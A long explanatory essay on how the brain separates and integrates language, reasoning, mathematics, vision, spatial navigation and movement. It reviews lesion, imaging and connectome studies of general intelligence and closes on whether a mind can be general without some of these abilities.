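Fedorenko and colleagues make the same case for thought in general. Patients with severe aphasia have solved arithmetic problems, worked out causes and effects, understood other people's false beliefs and found their way around. Michalowski adds in *Separating logic and language* that people with aphasia can still play chess and manage the family's finances. In healthy people, the language network shows little activity while they calculate, read computer code or think about someone else's state of mind.

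Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the reverse dissociation exists, in which people have good language but impaired reasoning. One of their examples, Down syndrome, is doubtful, since many people with it have particular trouble with grammar. A better example is patients who speak normally after a brain injury but can no longer solve problems.

### The patients who could not reason

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) studied much larger groups of patients and reached a different conclusion in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*. They gave a card-sorting test to 81 people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere. The cards show shapes that differ in colour, form and number, and the patient has to work out which feature to sort by, told only whether each choice is correct. The examiner later changes the rule without warning. Patients with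 aphasia completed an average of 2.6 out of 6 rounds, while those without it completed 4.4. Scores rose with the patients' ability to understand speech (a correlation of 0.46), but not reliably with their ability to name things, repeat words or speak fluently. The seven patients with the worst comprehension each completed at most one round.

Differences between the patients probably explain much of the disagreement. Kean's S.A. is almost certainly the man with the same initials in Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), *Agrammatic but numerate*, since the illness and the ages match and Varley worked on both studies. In 2005 S.A. scored 49 out of 100 on sentences that make sense either way round, no better than guessing. But he matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, where guessing would give about 16, so he had lost grammar but kept many word meanings. The patients Baldo and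 colleagues call severely aphasic fail even simple word-and-picture tests and cannot produce meaningful speech. Baldo and colleagues suspect that these patients have lost their inner speech too. The two sides agree about grammar, since Baldo and colleagues also report that many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well on their tests.

The tasks also differ. Card sorting requires people to hold a rule in mind, notice that it has stopped working and drop it, and talking to oneself may well help with that. In Kean's number task, the rule stayed the same until the participant found it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Baldo's group had earlier found that aphasic patients also did badly on pattern puzzles, at which S.A. and G.S. excelled. Some patients may simply misunderstand the task. *Under pressure*, a paper on blood pressure and aphasia, points out that examiners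 normally give the instructions for a standard "non-verbal" pattern test aloud. Baldo and colleagues reply that their patients got the first, easy items right, which suggests that most understood the task.

Kean and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the strokes may have damaged reasoning areas next to language areas. In the card-sorting study, the average injury was more than three times as large in patients with aphasia as in those without. Baldo and colleagues got the same result after correcting for the size of the injury, but this does not account for its location. They accept that language and reasoning might depend on distinct networks that overlap in the brain.

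If two men can reason well without grammar, then reasoning does not need grammar, no matter how many other patients have lost both. Nobody has shown the same for word meanings in a patient who had lost them completely. The scans make it likely that reasoning does not need word meanings either, because the language network also handles those and barely responded to reasoning. This is compatible with the view of Baldo and colleagues, who claim that language *helps* with hard problems, not that reasoning is impossible without it. They cite experiments in which healthy people did worse on reasoning tasks while repeating nonsense syllables. Kean and colleagues object that many such experiments lack an equally difficult non-verbal distraction for comparison, and that repeating syllables mostly occupies the speech areas rather than the language network.

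### Mathematics

Mathematical notation has something like a grammar. The expressions 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same symbols in a different order, just as "the man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man" contain the same words. Varley and colleagues tested S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia on both kinds of problem. All three scored at chance on the sentences but could do the subtractions, including those with negative answers. They could also work out expressions with brackets inside brackets, and write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and so on. They had more trouble with number words. S.A. understood digits perfectly but matched spoken numbers above 20 to the right digits less than half the time.

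Arithmetic is a small part of mathematics, and advanced mathematics might depend more on language. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. Participants listened to mathematical statements, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. They also judged statements of similar length and complexity about history and nature.

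When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used regions on both sides of the brain: the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe), parts of the lower temporal lobe, and the prefrontal cortex. Algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all engaged nearly the same regions. Statements about history and nature engaged areas that hardly overlapped with these. In the other academics, the advanced mathematical statements did not engage the mathematical regions, presumably because the listeners couldn't understand them, but ordinary numbers and formulas engaged much the same regions as in the mathematicians.

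The mathematics regions overlap with the multiple demand network, so they might just respond to difficulty. Amalric and Dehaene's results make that unlikely. The mathematicians did about equally well on both kinds of statement (63 and 65 per cent correct), and even mathematics they found easy produced more activity in these regions than non-mathematical statements they found hard. But there is evidence that the regions also have other uses. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023), people memorised sequences of 16 high and low tones, some of which had a compact description, such as "two pairs, then four alternations, and repeat". The areas that tracked this structure overlapped extensively with those for calculation and much less with those for language. So the network may deal with abstract patterns, of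 which numbers are only one kind.

Amalric and Dehaene allow one exception. People seem to store some arithmetic facts, such as multiplication tables, in verbal form.

Comparing experts with non-experts can't show how the experts' brains came to differ. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says that arithmetic might lay the foundation for advanced mathematics, or that expertise might change how people do arithmetic. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, came closer to an answer by following children from the end of preschool to second grade. They collected 149 scans, a year apart for each child, while the children judged spoken statements about arithmetic, geometry, general knowledge and people.

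The regions that form the mathematics network in adults already responded more to mathematics than to the other topics at the children's first scan, at age five or six. As the children grew older, three of the eight regions became more selective for mathematics, mostly because tissue that was already selective became more so, though some other tissue also became selective. Geometry had its own region at the back of the left temporal lobe but otherwise shared the network with arithmetic.

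So school does not build this network from nothing. But five-year-olds have been hearing and using number words for years, so the result doesn't show that the network is innate. Morfoisse and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of teaching from that of growing up, because time at school and age were strongly correlated in their sample (0.92).

### Vision

Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, where neurons respond to simple features such as the edges that Hubel and Wiesel studied. Two main pathways run forward from there. The *ventral* pathway goes down into the temporal lobe and identifies objects. To do this, it has to discard most of what changes from moment to moment, because a cup remains a cup when it moves, turns or falls into shadow. The *dorsal* pathway goes up into the parietal lobe and keeps those details, such as where the cup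 is and which way its handle points.

Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed this division in 1982, after experiments on monkeys. In one task, a monkey found food by choosing the right object. In another, it had to choose whichever covered food well was nearer to a landmark. Damage to the lower temporal lobe impaired performance on the object task, while damage to the parietal lobe impaired performance on the landmark task, a pattern that lesion researchers call a double dissociation and hope to find.

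A patient known as D.F. led Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues to revise the account in 1991. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged her ventral pathway. When they showed her a slot in an upright disc, she could not say which way it slanted, or turn a card in her hand to match. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Conversely, some patients with parietal damage can describe an object but reach for it clumsily. Goodale and Milner concluded that the dorsal pathway guides actions towards things as well as locating them.

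D.F.'s case is less clear-cut than it first looked, partly because her parietal lobes also had some damage. Thomas Schenk later found that her grasp stopped matching the size of objects when she could no longer touch them at the end of the reach, which suggests that she had been using touch to calibrate her hand. Goodale's group disputed that interpretation. The two pathways also constantly exchange information, so they are better described as parts of one visual system with different emphases than as two separate systems.

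Some areas within the ventral pathway are more specialised. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used brain scans to identify a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds far more to faces than to other objects. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through this area in an epilepsy patient, who said that the doctor's face seemed to change into someone else's while the doctor's suit and tie looked the same. The scans show that the patch takes part in seeing faces, and the stimulation shows that changing its activity changes what the person sees.

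### Space

To find its way home in the dark, an animal has to keep track of where it is. The main systems for this are in the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Most of what we know about them comes from electrodes in rats and mice.

**Direction and speed.** *Head-direction cells* fire when the animal faces a particular way, like the needle of a compass, and other cells fire faster as it runs faster. If the animal runs at speed s for a short time Δt in direction θ, its position changes by:

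Δx = s·cos θ·Δt

Δy = s·sin θ·Δt

A rat that runs north-east at 20 centimetres a second for half a second has moved about 7 centimetres north and 7 east. Adding up such steps is called path integration, and it is the task involved in the dispute over grid cells in artificial networks.

**Grid cells.** Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues described these cells in the entorhinal cortex in 2005. Because a grid cell fires at every point of its hexagonal pattern, one cell can't tell the animal where it is, just as a clock that shows only minutes can't tell anyone the hour. Cells with the same spacing form a group, and together they show how far the animal is through the current repeat of the pattern. Along a straight track, a group with spacing λ gives:

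phase = x mod λ

This is the remainder after dividing the position x by λ. Suppose that three groups have spacings of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres and that the rat is 170 centimetres along the track. The remainders are 20, 10 and 20. That combination does not come up again for another 600 centimetres, so three short patterns can jointly label a much longer track. (The real spacings aren't such round numbers, and the cells are noisy.)

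John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus in 1971. A place cell typically fires when the rat is in one part of a small enclosure. This would happen if the cell added up inputs from several groups of grid cells and fired only where their activity peaked together. Different place cells cover different spots, so researchers can work out a rat's location from which cells are firing.

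Small errors in path integration add up, so the brain needs landmarks to correct them. If experimenters rotate a prominent landmark while a rat is away, the spots where its place cells fire usually rotate to match. Other cells fire near walls and can help reset the rat's estimate of its position.

The step from grid cells to place cells is the least certain. Place cells appear in young rats before grid cells have matured, and they keep working when treatments disrupt the grids, so they must be able to use other information, such as the distance to a wall.

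Recordings like these show only that the cells' activity correlates with position. In 1982, Richard Morris, O'Keefe and colleagues tested the effect of removing the hippocampus by putting rats in a pool of cloudy water. Rats without a hippocampus could swim straight to a platform they could see, but had great difficulty using the layout of the room to learn where a hidden one was. More recently, researchers artificially activated mice's place cells for the site of a reward, and the mice behaved as if they had reached it.

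In people with epilepsy, electrodes implanted for medical reasons have detected similar cells during virtual navigation. But people who lose the hippocampus on both sides also stop forming new memories of what happens to them, so such an injury cannot show what a mind would be like if it lacked only a sense of space.

### Movement

The primary motor cortex, a strip across the top of the brain, sends commands through the spinal cord to the muscles. Different stretches of it control the leg, the hand and the face, and damage on one side causes weakness or paralysis on the other side of the body. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from single neurons in this area while monkeys moved a handle in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one direction and gradually less for others:

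firing rate = b + k·cos(θ − θₚ)

θ is the direction of the movement, θₚ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average firing rate and k sets how strongly direction affects that rate. A single neuron's firing rate is ambiguous, because it is the same for movements at equal angles on either side of the preferred direction. To read the direction from a group of neurons, Georgopoulos drew an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, made the arrow longer the more the neuron fired above its average, and added up the arrows. The sum pointed close to where the monkey's hand was going.

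The firing of neurons in motor cortex varies with force and posture as well as direction, but the signals are still good enough to steer a machine. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman who had been unable to move her arms for almost 15 years used an implant in her motor cortex to guide a robot arm and drink coffee from a bottle. Her motor cortex could still produce usable commands years after they had stopped reaching her muscles.

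Commands are not enough for a smooth movement, because information from the senses arrives late. By the time someone has seen where their hand is, the hand has moved on. The cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain, appears to deal with the delay by predicting what a command will do. It receives a copy of the command along with information about the body's present state, and estimates what the senses should report next. When the report comes in, the difference is an error that can improve later predictions:

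prediction = F(current state, command)

error = actual sensation − prediction

F stands for what the cerebellum has learned about how this particular body responds. In 2007 Chris Miall and colleagues tested the idea by disrupting the cerebellum with magnetic pulses just before people reached for a target. Their errors were consistent with the brain aiming from where the hand had been about 140 milliseconds earlier, as expected if the prediction had failed and only old information was left.

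Throwing at a target through prism glasses, which shift the view sideways, shows how the predictions improve. Healthy people miss at first, gradually correct their aim, and then miss in the opposite direction when they take the glasses off. Many patients with damage to the cerebellum never adjust, so they keep missing with the glasses on and throw normally as soon as they take them off. These patients can move and see their mistakes, but they don't learn from them in the usual way.

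### How far apart are these abilities?

The division between language and formal reasoning in adults has some of the best support of all these divisions, because the evidence from patients and scans agrees. It counts against the version of the breadth claim in which a missing ability damages the rest. S.A. has lived without grammar for decades with no noticeable damage to his arithmetic or his reasoning about patterns. But he learned all three before he fell ill. Dolan (2026) notes in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* that people may need language to learn to reason logically, even if the adult brain later keeps the two apart. People who never had an ability are a better test of that possibility than people who lost one.

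The other borders are less clear. Mathematics uses regions that also respond to many other demanding tasks. Vision, space and movement overlap, since much of the dorsal pathway's function is to guide the hand, and the hippocampus relies on information about both what the eyes can see and how the body has moved. A machine with one module for each of the five categories would not follow the brain's organisation. Parts of the brain are highly specialised, but often for something narrower than these categories, such as faces or the direction of the head, or much broader, such as abstract patterns of any kind.

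It is also unclear how much of this arrangement intelligence requires. Kean and colleagues leave open whether language and logic are separate in the brain because they need different computations or because of an accident of evolution. They suggest training artificial networks to see whether the same division appears. Kean told Dolan that the human arrangement need not be "the only architecture capable of supporting complex thought".

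## How does the brain join these abilities together?

Someone assembling a bookcase from printed instructions uses the language network to read, the ventral pathway to recognise the panels and the motor cortex to turn the hex key. None of these systems could do the job alone, so information has to pass between them at the right moment. Neuroscientists have proposed several ways the brain might do this, and it could use more than one. For example, one mechanism could keep the steps of a task in order while another stores what the brain knows about bolts.

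### A network that assembles each step

The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan thinks the multiple demand network keeps the steps in order. On his account, it divides a task into parts and brings together what each part needs, such as a rule, the objects it applies to and an action, before moving on to the next. That would explain why the same frontal and parietal regions are active in tasks that seem to have little in common. It would also explain why the network is linked to *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists usually measure with puzzles that take several steps.

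If the network has to pick the right rule for each step, a task should get harder when there are more rules to pick from, even if each step is as easy as before. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested this on 36 adults, who memorised either two or four rules before each run. Each rule paired a geometric shape with a picture. When a shape appeared, participants watched pictures for about half a minute, one a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw the picture paired with that shape. They had to ignore a picture from a different rule.

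Only one rule applied at a time, and everyone could recall all the rules before and after each run. But participants with lower fluid intelligence missed more targets when they had four rules to remember, and their multiple demand regions responded more weakly to the pictures that mattered. They remembered the rule but seem to have had trouble focusing on it. The effect was small, because nobody missed many targets.

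Brain injuries can show more about causes than scans can. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* (MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of patients with brain lesions by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues. Patients who had lost more of the multiple demand network had also lost more fluid intelligence. Damage to the language network instead predicted trouble producing words, after the researchers accounted for differences in fluid intelligence. This is the best evidence that solving new problems depends on the multiple demand network and not just on how much healthy brain a person has.

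MacGregor and colleagues then asked whether the multiple demand network also contributes to understanding speech. They tested 19 people with old brain injuries but no aphasia. Those with more damage to the network needed distorted sentences to be clearer before they could make out half the words. But they understood clear sentences containing ambiguous words just as well as those with less damage. The network seems to help when speech is hard to hear, but not in ordinary comprehension. With so few patients, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

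Duncan's account explains less fully how the network selects the rule, object and action for the next step. Until someone explains that, the account locates part of intelligence in the frontal and parietal lobes without explaining how it works.

### A hub for knowledge about things

A person's knowledge of dogs includes their shape, their bark, the feel of their fur and the word "dog". The brain seems to store such features in or near the regions that handle sight, sound, touch and speech. Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph, Timothy Rogers and colleagues argue that it also needs a hub, in the front part of each temporal lobe, that learns which features go together.

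A lemon looks more like a tennis ball than a banana, so a system that relied on appearance alone would group it with the ball. A system that relied on any other single kind of feature would make different mistakes. A hub is useful because it receives all these kinds of features and can learn that lemons and bananas belong together.

If this is right, damage to the hub should impair knowledge of a thing whether the person sees it, hears it or reads its name, while damage to one of the outlying regions should impair knowledge of only one kind of feature. The main evidence comes from *semantic dementia*, a disease that gradually destroys the front of the temporal lobes, usually on both sides. Early on, patients still speak fluently, find their way around and remember what they did yesterday, but they lose their knowledge of what things are.

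Sasha Bozeat and colleagues reported in 2000 that patients tended to fail on the same items whether the test used words, pictures or sounds. In a later experiment, they showed patients a drawing, took it away and asked them to draw it from memory a few seconds later. One patient drew a duck with four legs. The patient had kept what most animals have in common but lost what is particular to ducks, as one would expect if a shared store of knowledge were fading.

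The disease also damages tissue beyond the proposed hub, so in 2010 Gorana Pobric, Elizabeth Jefferies and Lambon Ralph used magnetic pulses on healthy people instead. As predicted, pulses over the front of the temporal lobe slowed the naming of both living and man-made things, while pulses over a parietal region involved in handling objects slowed only the naming of man-made things.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one hub or several. Damage on the left tends to affect names more and damage on the right tends to affect faces more, which suggests at least some division of labour. The hub also doesn't connect everything. In 2001 Marinella Cappelletti and colleagues described a man with semantic dementia, I.H., who had lost most of his knowledge of words and objects but could still calculate almost normally.

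### Broadcasting a result

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains a *global workspace*. Many specialised systems work at the same time, mostly without access to one another's results. They compete to put information into the workspace, which can hold very little, and the information that gets in becomes available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later suggested that neurons with long fibres, many of them in the frontal and parietal lobes, broadcast this information.

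Its supporters offer this as a theory of consciousness. It also includes a claim about how information travels that could be true even if the theory doesn't explain experience. A specialised system should be able to do its own job without the workspace, but should need the workspace to pass its result to a system with a different job.

Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested this with arithmetic in 2009. They asked people to add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the answer with 5. In one version, they flashed the digit so briefly between other shapes that participants did not consciously see it. People could still do the arithmetic or the comparison by itself better than chance, but they could not do the arithmetic and then compare the result. This failure may not be evidence for a workspace, because two operations are harder than one, and a very faint signal might fade during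 the first even in a brain with no workspace.

A much larger test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The rivals were the workspace theory and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. The Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

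The workspace theory predicted that the frontal lobes would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the workspace would then need updating. The frontal lobes did carry information about the kind of picture, and their activity briefly synchronised with that of visual areas. But they carried little about other visible details, such as which way a face was turned, and the researchers found no general burst when the picture disappeared. (Integrated information theory also failed one of its main tests, because the lasting synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear.)

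This result is mixed for the claim about broadcasting. The frontal lobes may receive something like a summary of what the visual system has worked out, rather than a full copy. Or they may receive details only when a task requires them, and participants usually had no reason to care which way a face was turned. In that case the workspace would behave much like Duncan's network, which occupies some of the same regions, and the two theories might describe a single system.

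### Using one code for many kinds of map

The brain might also join domains by using the same code in each of them. The grid cells that help a rat keep track of its position would be useful for anything that varies along two dimensions. Suppose that someone knows three imaginary birds, which differ only in the length of their necks and legs:

from bird A to bird B: neck +2, legs +1

from bird A to bird C: neck −1, legs +3

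from bird B to bird C: neck −1 − 2 = −3, legs +3 − 1 = +2

The last line comes from subtraction and needs no new observation. The same subtraction would give a walker a shortcut between two places, each of which they had reached only from home.

Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens looked for such a map in people in 2016. Participants learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird's neck and legs start to change and imagined how it would look if the change continued. A scan cannot pick out single grid cells, but the hexagonal pattern has axes 60 degrees apart, and researchers expect the combined signal to be slightly stronger when movement lines up with one of them:

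signal = b + k·cos(6(θ − φ))

θ is the direction of change, which depends on how fast the neck grows compared with the legs, φ is the angle of the grid, b is the average signal and k is the size of the effect. The researchers estimated φ from some of the data and tested it on the rest. They found the six-fold pattern in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells were first discovered, and in several other regions, including the middle of the frontal lobes. Seongmin Park, Douglas Miller and Erie Boorman reported a similar signal in 2021 while people compared strangers who differed in competence and popularity.

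Recordings from single cells give more direct evidence. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to use a joystick to change the pitch of a tone. Some cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of these cells also acted as place or grid cells when the same rats walked around.

The brain seems to reuse its navigation machinery, but it is less clear how much thinking depends on it. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the entorhinal cortex of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who then stopped forming new memories of events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly better than before the operation. A map-like code in that region therefore can't be necessary for everything such a test measures, although other regions with the six-fold signal might have taken its place. Reusing a code also isn't the same as transfer, and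 these experiments didn't test whether learning one map made people faster at learning an unrelated one.

### General intelligence as a property of the whole network

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical factor called *g*, the general factor, reflects this tendency. It typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, according to *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026). Some neuroscientists suspect that *g* depends more on how well the whole brain is connected than on any one region.

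To test this, they treat the brain as a network of about 85 to 400 regions, or *nodes*. They can link the nodes by physical wiring, which they estimate from how water spreads along nerve fibres. They can also link them by activity, counting two regions as connected if their signals rise and fall together while a person rests in the scanner. Researchers call these maps connectomes too, but each node contains millions of neurons.

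*Global efficiency* measures how few steps it takes to get from one node to another. The distance d between two nodes is the smallest number of links that joins them, and the efficiency of the network is the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes:

E = (sum of 1/d over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Take six nodes in a ring, each linked to the node on either side. There are 15 pairs. Six are one step apart, six are two steps apart and three, the opposite ones, are three steps apart:

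E = (6 × 1 + 6 × ½ + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 15 = 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.667

Now add a link between two opposite nodes. Their distance falls from three steps to one, and no other distance changes:

E = (7 × 1 + 6 × ½ + 2 × ⅓) ÷ 15 ≈ 10.67 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.711

If every node had a link to every other, the efficiency would be 1, but a brain wired like that would need an enormous amount of space and energy. A *small-world* network is a compromise. It has tight local clusters and enough long links to keep distances short. *Small-worldness* compares a network with random networks that have the same number of nodes and links:

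small-worldness = (C ÷ C_random) ÷ (L ÷ L_random)

C is the clustering, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over the nodes. L is the average distance. If a brain had a clustering of 0.5 and an average distance of 2.2, and the random networks had 0.25 and 2.0, its small-worldness would be 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. Anything above 1 usually counts as small-world. A network can become more efficient without becoming more small-world. The ring, for example, still scores zero with its extra link, because no node has two neighbours that are linked to each other.

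### Two large studies that disagree

Human brains generally have small-world networks. Researchers disagree about whether this property is stronger in people with higher g, and two large recent studies found opposite results.

In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026) studied 831 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans and test scores. They combined the brain's physical wiring and resting activity in a single model, and checked their results in another 145 people (Petrova, 2026, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*). They found that people with higher g had more small-world brains. Models that used connections across the whole brain predicted g better than models restricted to one network, and weak, long-distance links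 were especially informative.

They also linked g to regions with high *modal control*, which in theory can push the brain into hard-to-reach states. This link is difficult to interpret because, according to the full title of *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, measures of control share so much variance that researchers cannot easily assign them to separate kinds of intelligence.

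Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025) present opposing evidence in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, a conference paper that they later expanded for the journal *Cerebral Cortex*. They used only resting brain activity, from 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, and repeated the analysis in 847 adults. Neither global efficiency nor small-worldness was meaningfully related to general ability. Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that the same was true of all nine whole-brain measures in the expanded paper, even when the researchers combined them.

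Measures of individual regions did much better, and 15 of 16 were related to ability in the children. The best was the strength of a region's connections within its own community of closely linked regions. Stronger connections of this kind went with higher scores in some regions, including the cerebellum, and with lower scores in others, including parts of the temporal cortex. This could help explain why the whole-brain measures failed, since averaging over the brain can cancel out opposite effects.

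The two teams' disagreement is more likely to come from how they built their networks than from whom they studied. Molloy's 847 adults also came from the Human Connectome Project, which has data on only 1,206 adults, so at least 472 people must have been in both studies (831 + 847 − 1,206). Two other large studies also support this explanation. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, analysed resting activity in four separate samples. Buchanan and colleagues analysed physical wiring in by far the largest group.

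| Study | People | Network built from | Whole-brain measures and g | Regional measures and g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilcox and colleagues | 831 adults, plus 145 | Wiring and resting activity together | Higher g with more small-worldness | Higher g with more regions of high modal control |
| Molloy and colleagues | 5,937 children, plus 847 adults | Resting activity | No meaningful link | Reliable links, largely repeated in adults |
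| Metzen and colleagues | Over 2,000, mostly adults | Resting activity | None for efficiency or small-worldness; clustering linked in two samples | No region consistent across samples |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 38,824 adults | Wiring | Modest links for efficiency and clustering | Modest links in most regions |

Both studies that included wiring found a link between g and whole-brain measures, but both studies of resting activity alone found no link between g and efficiency or small-worldness. An early study of resting activity did report that more intelligent people have more efficient brains, but Metzen and colleagues note that it included only 19 people. Later studies of 29 and 54 people found no link between intelligence and whole-brain efficiency.

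Brain size complicates the results for wiring. When Buchanan's team measured connections by counting the fibre paths that their software traced, people whose whole-brain measures were one standard deviation higher typically scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher on g. But the number of paths had a 0.80 correlation with brain volume, and people with larger brains tend to score slightly higher. When the researchers corrected for the size of each region, the average regional link with g fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They point out that the wiring of a bigger brain may have more capacity, so the correction may remove a real effect. A measure of how orderly the fibres are, which has little to do with brain size, was also related to g, though somewhat less strongly.

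Buchanan and colleagues gave each link a strength, so a network with stronger links throughout will get a higher efficiency score even if its layout is the same. Settling the dispute over small-worldness would require calculating it from wiring, from activity and from both together in the same people, allowing for brain size each time.

Molloy's positive result for single regions looks more reliable, because it came from a very large sample and largely replicated in a second one. Metzen's failure to find consistent regions is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Her team tested different regional measures, and their statistical method for selecting the most useful regions can pick different ones each time when many regions carry overlapping information.

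Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) showed this overlap clearly in *Choosing explanation over performance*. They predicted g from the activity links of 610 adults, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the real scores. Leaving out any one of seven brain networks made no significant difference. In most conditions, the links of a single attention or control network predicted g about as well as those of the whole brain. In *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025) measured how closely brain activity follows the wiring. The average over the whole brain was related to g in only one of eight conditions, while the pattern across regions predicted g in seven. Information about g seems to be spread widely through the brain, but averaging over the whole brain loses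 most of it.

### What differences between people can show

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences in g. Even a perfect prediction of g would not explain how a mind works. A feature of the brain could be necessary for joining abilities together and still have no correlation with g, if every healthy brain has enough of it. Legs, for example, are essential to running, but the number of legs does not predict who will win a race, because all the runners have two. Molloy's results show that differences in small-worldness, as her team measured it, do not explain why some people score higher than others, but they don't show that intelligence can do without a small-world brain.

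A brain feature can be associated with high scores without causing them. Marek (2026) found that in the project that supplied Molloy's data on children, socioeconomic status had the strongest links with brain organisation, possibly through sleep and stress. A child's circumstances could therefore affect both the wiring and the test scores. When Thiele's group adjusted for household income in adults, the same networks came out as good or bad predictors, so income is unlikely to explain everything. Learning may also change the wiring, in which case ability would partly cause the connections. In Our Narratives' interview *Ramsey Wilcox*, Wilcox accepts that his team's results do not justify strict causal conclusions.

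It isn't even certain that g corresponds to a single thing in the brain. Wilcox argues that test scores rise and fall together because every complex task depends on the same overall architecture. He compares that architecture to a house's plumbing, which limits where water can go, and executive control to the taps. But in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores could be correlated without any general ability. Suppose that each test draws on n small, independent processes, all equally important, and that two tests have m of them in common. Then:

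correlation between the tests = m ÷ n

If two tests each use 20 processes and have 8 in common, their scores correlate at 0.4. A set of tests like this would produce a g factor in a mind with no central integrator and nothing special about its overall wiring.

The article that accompanies Wilcox's interview suggests that, if human intelligence comes from the organisation of the whole system, scaling up a machine's specialised abilities may not be enough to match it. That may be true, but studies of g give it little support. They compare people whose brains have roughly the same design, so they can't show how a mind with a different design would work. Lesions, magnetic pulses and experiments like Sackur and Dehaene's are more useful because they change or block something and reveal what stops working.

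### What any integrating system has to do

Some requirements come from the task itself, so they apply to a machine as much as to a brain. In the earlier example, the builder's drawing shows a panel with its holes on the left, while the real panel is lying face down. Most of what the builder can see and remember is irrelevant to this step, so a brain or machine doing it has to *select* what matters now and keep the rest from interfering. It also has to *hold* the goal and any half-finished results, because working out which way to turn the panel is useless if the answer is lost before the hands move.

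The system must then *translate* the answer into a form that can guide the hands, such as turning the phrase "holes on the left" into a rotation of the wrists. If there are two panels, a white one with three holes and a brown one with four, it must also *bind* each feature to the right object. If it registered only that white, brown, three and four were all present, it could not determine which panel to pick up.

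Finally, sources can disagree, and the system has to *reconcile* them. When two estimates of the same quantity contain independent random errors, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each by its reliability:

combined estimate = (v/σᵥ² + t/σₜ²) ÷ (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²)

Here v is the estimate from vision, t is the estimate from touch, and σᵥ and σₜ are their typical errors. If a bolt looks 52 millimetres long, give or take 1, and feels 55 millimetres long, give or take 2, the best estimate is 52.6 millimetres. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people who judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch came close to following this rule, and relied more on touch when the ridge was made harder to see. The rule comes from statistics, and it works equally well for a robot with a camera and a pressure sensor.

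None of these functions requires a hub or a workspace, but having one can reduce the number of links between systems. Connecting each of n specialised systems directly to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 two-way links, whereas connecting them all to a hub takes only n. For five systems, that is 10 direct links or 5 through a hub, and for twenty it is 190 or 20. Long connections take up space in the brain and use energy. An engineer who could build them using little of either might prefer to make all 190 and avoid a hub, because a hub's failure damages knowledge of every kind of thing at once, as in semantic dementia.

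## Can a mind be general without some of these abilities?

S.A., the man who still reasons well without grammar, had normal language until he fell ill, so his case cannot show whether a child could learn to reason well without language. In Nautilus' *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind* (2019), Anna Ivanova compares language to scaffolding, which builders need during construction and can then remove. Sight, movement or memory might also be needed only while a mind develops. Studying people who lacked an ability from birth or early childhood can help settle this, but such people are rare, so most of the studies are small.

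### Growing up blind

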